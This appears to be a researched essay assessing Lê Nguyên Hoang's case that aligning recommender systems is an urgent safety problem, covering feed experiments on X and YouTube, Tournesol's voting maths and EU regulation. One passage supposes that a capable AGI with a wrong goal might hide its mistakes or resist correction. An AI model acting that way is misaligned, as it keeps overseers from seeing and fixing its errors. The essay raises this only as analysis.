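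The choice of topics limits what the experiments can show about Hoang's examples. Liu and colleagues avoided vaccine scepticism because exposing people to it would have been unethical. They accept that opinions may be easier to change on less prominent topics than guns and wages. That could apply to a parent who has never thought much about measles, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

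### Engagement against what people say they want

The third harm has the best evidence, though it comes from Twitter (now X), not YouTube. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of posts in February 2023 for each of 806 American Twitter users: the ten that the platform's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They then asked the users about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

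The algorithm's selection was 0.47 standard deviations angrier and 0.24 more hostile to political opponents, and it left readers feeling worse about the other side. Users liked it very slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political posts less than the most recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. For political posts at least, this is the gap Hoang describes between what holds people's attention and what they want.

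When Milli and colleagues ranked the same posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell. But most of the improvement came from dropping posts by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

A newer study suggests how the gap arises. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users which values mattered to them, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify those values in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Posts that X's algorithm favoured tended to go against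 their values, with a correlation of −0.15. This mismatch was clear for Democrats and close to zero for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but Democrats often replied to posts that went against their values, perhaps to argue. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If the algorithm treats an angry reply as a sign of interest, it will show the user more posts that make them angry. The researchers haven't yet tested this explanation with an experiment.

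### Changing the feed on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to alter X's feed without the company's permission. The extension used a language model to spot posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them up or down as participants browsed. EurekAlert! reported that the experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants.

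People who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points cooler, according to Northeastern University. The software reordered posts without removing any, so the order alone was enough to change feelings. The change was small, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from a heated campaign and from users whose feeds were already full of politics.

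*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment, the most useful one for Hoang's case. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and their feelings about the other party didn't change.

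Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this is because people had followed some of the conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. Lasting effects like this may also explain why a large 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no change in political attitudes after switching the algorithm off, a result that had seemed to suggest that the algorithm had no effect on them.

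The result doesn't transfer easily to YouTube. The shift appeared among about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. Only a quarter of participants had been using it, and they may differ from the rest. X also has a different owner from YouTube and far more political content. TikTok is closer to YouTube, and *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that its feed treated Republican and Democratic bots differently across more than 280,000 recommendations. Because bots have no opinions, this is evidence only about what the feed shows its users.

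### Evidence on neglected news

Mute news is harder to test for because researchers first need a list of the news people should have seen. News in general is a rough substitute. YouTube's algorithm favours entertainment over news, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Auditing entertainment traps on YouTube*, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm demotes posts by traditional media.

Haroon's team ran an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. When the researchers nudged the algorithm towards balanced news, people watched more of it and didn't use YouTube any less. Nudging the users themselves had no observable effect. This strongly supports Hoang's view that promotion is the bottleneck, since the same people ignored news or watched it depending on what YouTube showed them.

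The experiments gave less support to the next step in Hoang's argument, since the extra news didn't make people's beliefs more accurate or increase their political participation. But ordinary news may be the wrong test. Hoang wants YouTube to promote things like vaccination and pandemic prevention, where one clear piece of advice could change what a person does, and the experiments didn't measure that effect.

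### Years of exposure

Experiments on individuals compare people who live in the same society, so if recommenders have made politics angrier for everybody, the comparison won't reveal it. As Milli and colleagues point out, even a chronological feed contains posts by creators who have learned what the algorithm rewards, so switching the algorithm off for one user doesn't restore the posts that would have existed without it.

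The effects of years of viewing could be larger or smaller than those of a few weeks. The accounts that people kept following on X suggest that some influence builds up, and the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* adds that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than an experiment lasts. Hoang makes a similar point, citing research on Google's search adverts in which users took weeks or months to change their behaviour. But that research was about "ad blindness", in which people learn to ignore adverts, so long exposure can also make people harder to influence.

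Hoang can point to this gap in the evidence when anyone cites the YouTube experiments as proof that the recommender is harmless. But he can't use it to show that the recommender causes thousands of deaths or distracts whole societies from their worst problems, because an effect that nobody has been able to measure could be large, small or zero. Liu and colleagues nearly ran out of people willing to take part in such long sessions, and they doubt that controlled experiments can detect effects much smaller than those they looked for. A proper test would probably require giving whole regions different recommenders for years, which only YouTube could do.

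## Aligning recommenders as an urgent safety problem

Hoang's case for urgency depends partly on the harm that recommenders do now, but his February 2020 forum post is mostly about what they could achieve if companies built them differently. Someone can doubt that YouTube has turned many people against vaccines and still think it could persuade more parents to vaccinate their children.

### Why Hoang puts short-term alignment first

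The post gives examples of good causes that better recommendations could help. Donors could save more lives if they knew which charities work best. Many people don't know how industrial farms treat animals, and Hoang suspects that some distrust of cultivated meat comes from misunderstanding. He also cites studies in which patients' mental health improved after they merely learned the principles of cognitive behavioural therapy.

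Hoang doesn't think facts are always enough. He notes that better-informed Republicans are typically more likely to deny climate change, perhaps because knowledge makes them better at fooling themselves. Sarcasm and caricature often get likes on social media. He wants recommenders to connect users with communities that respect people for changing their minds.

Science4All's strongest motive for caring about short-term alignment is his stated view that it is the most effective way to improve the odds of aligning AGI later. Work on YouTube or Facebook can attract engineers, philosophers and politicians who find AGI too speculative, and he thought the field might need hundreds of thousands of them. They would get practice at problems that AGI will also raise, such as combining the judgments of people who disagree and persuading a large company to change a profitable product.

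Hoang made the risk-factor argument in the forum thread *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, which a reader started after the documentary *The Social Dilemma* came out. A sceptic in the thread found many effects of social media terrible but saw no threat to humanity's long-term future. The argument addresses this objection because a risk factor need not itself be a catastrophe. Hoang added that recommenders distract even "the brightest of us". He noted that Bill Gates had put about 450 videos on YouTube, presumably because Gates thought competing for attention was worth his time.

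A later post written with Hoang's input, *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs*, applies the argument to AI. It argues that bad recommendations leave the public and politicians misinformed, and that misinformed politicians make disastrous decisions about advanced AI. To illustrate how dangers get neglected, it cites a report by the UN's climate panel that came out just as the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris Saint-Germain. But newspapers and television would have put Messi first too. To show that recommenders are a major risk factor, Hoang would have to show that people paid more attention to grave dangers before recommenders existed, or would pay more with a different recommender.

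### Vendrov and Nixon's estimate

Vendrov and Nixon made this case on the forum before Hoang, and in 2019 they tried to quantify it. They estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If aligned recommenders made that time 1% better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually, though they said the true figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller.

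They then scored the problem on a scale from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The scale adds up points for how large, neglected and solvable a problem is. Misaligned recommenders scored 20 to 23 for their direct effects and 23 to 26 for how much solving them would help with AGI. Climate change scored 20 and the risks from AI scored 27. The 23 to 26 range depends on a guess that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the AGI problem. Vendrov had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

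len.hoang.lnh liked the post but thought it underestimated the problem's size and neglect. He had discussed recommenders with people in healthcare, education, the media and AI safety, and after about half an hour nearly all of them admitted they had overlooked the issue. He found Vendrov and Nixon too optimistic about solving it. They had suggested that about 100 more people could solve much of the problem within a few years, and that companies would adopt aligned recommenders once someone had shown they were practical and profitable.

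Another commenter questioned whether there was a problem. Vendrov and Nixon conceded in 2021 that their evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative", but they still expected some changes to help, such as letting people describe in words what they want to see. The commenter replied that people might use such a feature to collect proof that their opponents are terrible. The one-sided feeds in the Twitter study by Milli's team later gave this worry some support.

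### Objections to the 2020 post

Readers of Hoang's post complained that he had called short-term alignment the greatest priority without comparing it with other causes. One suggested that campaigns aimed at companies might do more for animals, and that poor countries already had well-known health measures that needed no help from AI. Hoang replied that better information affects every other cause, so the scale of the problem was "at least that of any other EA cause".

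Recommenders affect every cause, but so do literacy and electricity, and that doesn't make any of them the best use of the next donation. The best use depends on how much one more researcher or campaigner would change. Hoang's argument that the problem is neglected was stronger in 2020 than it is now. Vendrov and Nixon had guessed that fewer than 100 people in the world worked on it full time, but researchers have since run many large experiments on feeds, and the European Union has begun to regulate them.

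Another reader noticed that Hoang's aligned recommender would promote his own concerns. Libertarians, socialists and feminists could all say that an aligned system would introduce people to their ideas. The average meat-eater, meanwhile, probably doesn't want videos about animal suffering. The objection shows that "what people want on reflection" is ambiguous. Hoang assumes that people who thought carefully would want to know how farms treat animals. He may be right, but a company that acts on this assumption overrides what its users say they want today.

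A third reader asked whether Facebook would need "alignment" at all if it wanted its users to be healthier, since ordinary changes to the product might be enough. Hoang agreed that many small changes could help a lot, but he thought a nearly perfect recommender was far out of reach because building one was "essentially solving AGI safety". This is a problem for his argument. If small changes are enough, the work is feasible but researchers will learn little about AGI from it, whereas they would learn more from pursuing a deep solution but be much less likely to succeed. He tries to resolve this by arguing that small changes don't last.

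### Whether recommenders are harder to align than AGI

According to len.hoang.lnh, recommenders might be harder to align than AGI for two reasons. The first is that engineers have to choose the right goal without an AGI to help them. The second is that recommenders are "Byzantine", a computer science term for systems in which some participants may behave in arbitrary or malicious ways. He applied it to recommenders because creators adapt to every change. If YouTube began to favour videos that cite scientific papers, for example, sellers of miracle cures would soon cite papers too.

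Vendrov and Nixon saw the same attackers as an advantage for research. Intelligence agencies and marketing firms constantly try to manipulate Facebook and Google, and no company could afford to hire testers with those resources. A method that withstood their attacks would have passed a much harder test than any possible in a laboratory.

But people will try to manipulate an AGI as well, so this difficulty isn't specific to recommenders. AGI also raises a problem that recommenders don't, because a very capable system with the wrong goal might hide its mistakes or resist correction. If YouTube makes a bad change, its engineers can reverse it the next day, and no creator can stop them. The lack of AI help also matters less now, because language models can already judge posts for hostility, as the software in the experiment on X did. Hoang's comparison is most convincing when applied to choosing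 a goal that still works when millions of people profit from gaming it.

The case for using recommenders as practice for aligning AGI has also weakened since 2020. At that time, they were almost the only AI systems with billions of users. Researchers can now study chatbots and AI agents, which have far more in common with AGI. Recommenders are still useful for studying collective decisions, because a single ranking rule has to serve people who disagree about what everyone should see.

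### How Tournesol scores videos

Tournesol is Hoang's attempt to let people make that decision together. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) starts from the rule that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Clicks are uncontrolled data, for the reason Hoang gave in his Delphi script, so Tournesol collects deliberate judgments from people whose identity it tries to check.

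A contributor picks two YouTube videos and moves a slider towards the one that deserves to be recommended more widely. With star ratings, a maths video with strict reviewers could score below a worse video with lenient ones. Comparisons avoid this problem. Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria: reliability, importance, power to engage, encouragement of better habits, clarity, accessibility to lay people, diversity and inclusion, low risk of backfiring, and entertainment.

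The software then turns each person's comparisons into scores. The original version used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If a and b are a contributor's scores for videos A and B, the model gives the probability that the contributor prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two videos with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises a video's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. The software finds the scores that best fit the contributor's choices. One flaw was that a slider left in the middle had no effect on the scores, although that position means the two videos are about equally good.

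Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the replacement, which Tournesol has used since September 2023. Let s be the slider's position, from −1 (B is far better) to 1 (A is far better), and let d be the difference a − b. The software chooses scores that make the following expression as small as possible when added up over all of a contributor's comparisons:

ln(sinh(d) / d) − s × d

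Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, and a small extra term keeps scores from growing without limit. Without that term, a slider in the middle (s = 0) gives the two videos equal scores, and a slider halfway towards A (s = 0.5) puts A about 1.8 points ahead. The software also adjusts for how each contributor uses the slider. In the 2021 data, an account called le_science4all often pushed the slider towards the ends, while another contributor stayed close to the middle.

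Finally, the software combines everyone's scores into one public score per video. Suppose five people give a video a score of 1 and an attacker gives it 100. The mean is (5 × 1 + 100) / 6 = 17.5, so one person has raised the result from 1 to 17.5. The median, or middle value, is still 1, and it would still be 1 if the attacker chose a million. Each contributor pulls the public score towards their own with a limited force that doesn't grow with distance, so exaggerating gains nothing. Hoang and colleagues call this principle "one voter, one unit force". With many contributors, the original version's public score approaches the median.

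The median gives no protection against fake accounts. An attacker's six accounts would outnumber the five honest people, and the median would jump to 100. Tournesol therefore trusts email addresses from institutions such as the World Health Organization, where nobody can easily create hundreds of accounts, and lets trusted people vouch for others. Everyone else shares a limited amount of voting power on each video, equal to two full votes plus a tenth of the trusted total. If 30 fully trusted people have publicly rated a video, a thousand fake accounts would share five votes.

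The newer version replaces the median with a score that only about a fifth of the votes fall below. If six people score a video at 80 and four score it at −80, the median is 80 but the new rule gives roughly −80. This favours videos that almost everyone finds acceptable, but a determined minority can now block a video that most people want to promote, which could easily happen to a good video about vaccines.

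### Who votes and who adopts the result

Voting is Hoang's best answer to the charge that he wants to impose his own values. A vegan's votes count as much as a meat-eater's, and a film about slaughterhouses will score low if most contributors don't think it deserves a wide audience. The code is open, so anyone can check how it turns votes into scores.

Tournesol's designers still make some of the choices. They picked the criteria and the rule that protects minorities, and they assume that 85% of the videos people rate on the platform are better than a random YouTube video. They have also considered giving experts more votes on subjects such as vaccination. That might make the scores more accurate, but someone would have to decide who counts as an expert.

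The bigger problem is that contributors may not be representative. Hoang and colleagues expected young, tech-savvy men to be overrepresented and considered giving more weight to groups with few contributors. By 2021, a few people had made most of the comparisons. Limiting each person's influence on a video's score makes individuals less powerful, but it doesn't add the opinions of people who never joined.

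By September 2024, more than 10,000 active Tournesol users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, according to Hoang and colleagues. That is about 19 comparisons per user, covering fewer than two in every million YouTube videos. A server with a four-core processor computed the scores. Chromeboard's *Tournesol Extension* listed more than 4,000 users of the Chrome extension in February 2026, and the Firefox version had 1,707 that May. The extensions, which show Tournesol's picks on YouTube's home page, together reach about three people for every million who visit YouTube each day. One commenter on *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* thought Tournesol was struggling to grow despite mature software, and another found it still immature, especially outside French.

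Tournesol can't make YouTube use its scores, and YouTube has little reason to because it earns money from viewing time. If YouTube did adopt them, creators and propagandists would have a much stronger motive to attack the vote. Tournesol's defences have worked at a scale where an attacker had little to gain. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, the settings that best resisted attackers made the scores less accurate when most users were honest.

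Another possibility is to let people choose among competing recommenders. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulated a society in which people either cooperate or cheat, and those stuck with a cheater can ask for a new partner. A recommender that always suggested cheaters received the most requests, because its users were never satisfied. Competition between recommenders generally left this society better off than engagement maximisers did. Real users may be less active, though. A Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's post said that customisation often fails because nobody uses it.

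### Two percent for the climate

A company could also act without waiting for a vote. In *Should YouTube make recommendations for the climate?*, Gibert, Hoang and Lambrecht propose that YouTube devote a modest share of its recommendations, such as 2%, to fighting climate change. They compare YouTube to a librarian, who can't display every book and is therefore responsible for the ones displayed. They also argue that YouTube has a duty of reparation, and that with 2 billion users even a small change could do a lot of good. In Stuff's *Online algorithm could help save the planet* (2025), they say the proposal could help climate action across the political spectrum.

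Hoang usually says that people watch a billion hours of YouTube a day and that 70% of this comes from recommendations. On those figures, 2% of recommended viewing is 14 million hours a day, or about 25 seconds per user. That assumes people would watch the climate videos as readily as the ones they replaced. Even those who watched might not change their beliefs, as with the balanced news in Haroon's experiments.

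Gibert and colleagues consider the objections that the plan would manipulate viewers, restrict free expression or start a slippery slope, and conclude that none seriously weakens it. They also compare versions that differ in how open and how centralised they are. Openness helps answer the charge of manipulation, since YouTube already influences viewers without telling them exactly how. The slippery slope objection is harder to dismiss, because if 2% can go to the climate, campaigners for other causes will ask for their own 2%, and YouTube will need a fair way to choose between them. It would also have to decide whether a video in favour of nuclear power counts as a climate video.

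### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act is more neutral, because it regulates how platforms run their recommenders without telling them which causes to promote. Platforms must explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube, must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. Every year they must assess whether their systems endanger public health, elections or mental well-being, reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. This partly addresses a complaint in VentureBeat's *Researchers turn to crowdsourcing for better YouTube recommendations* that outsiders could not audit these algorithms. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but enforcement has been slow. In October 2024 the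 Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok for details of their recommenders. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for its feed. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the law. A commenter on *Are we dropping the ball on recommendation AIs* said the enforcement team was understaffed and suggested that volunteers build tools to detect violations automatically.
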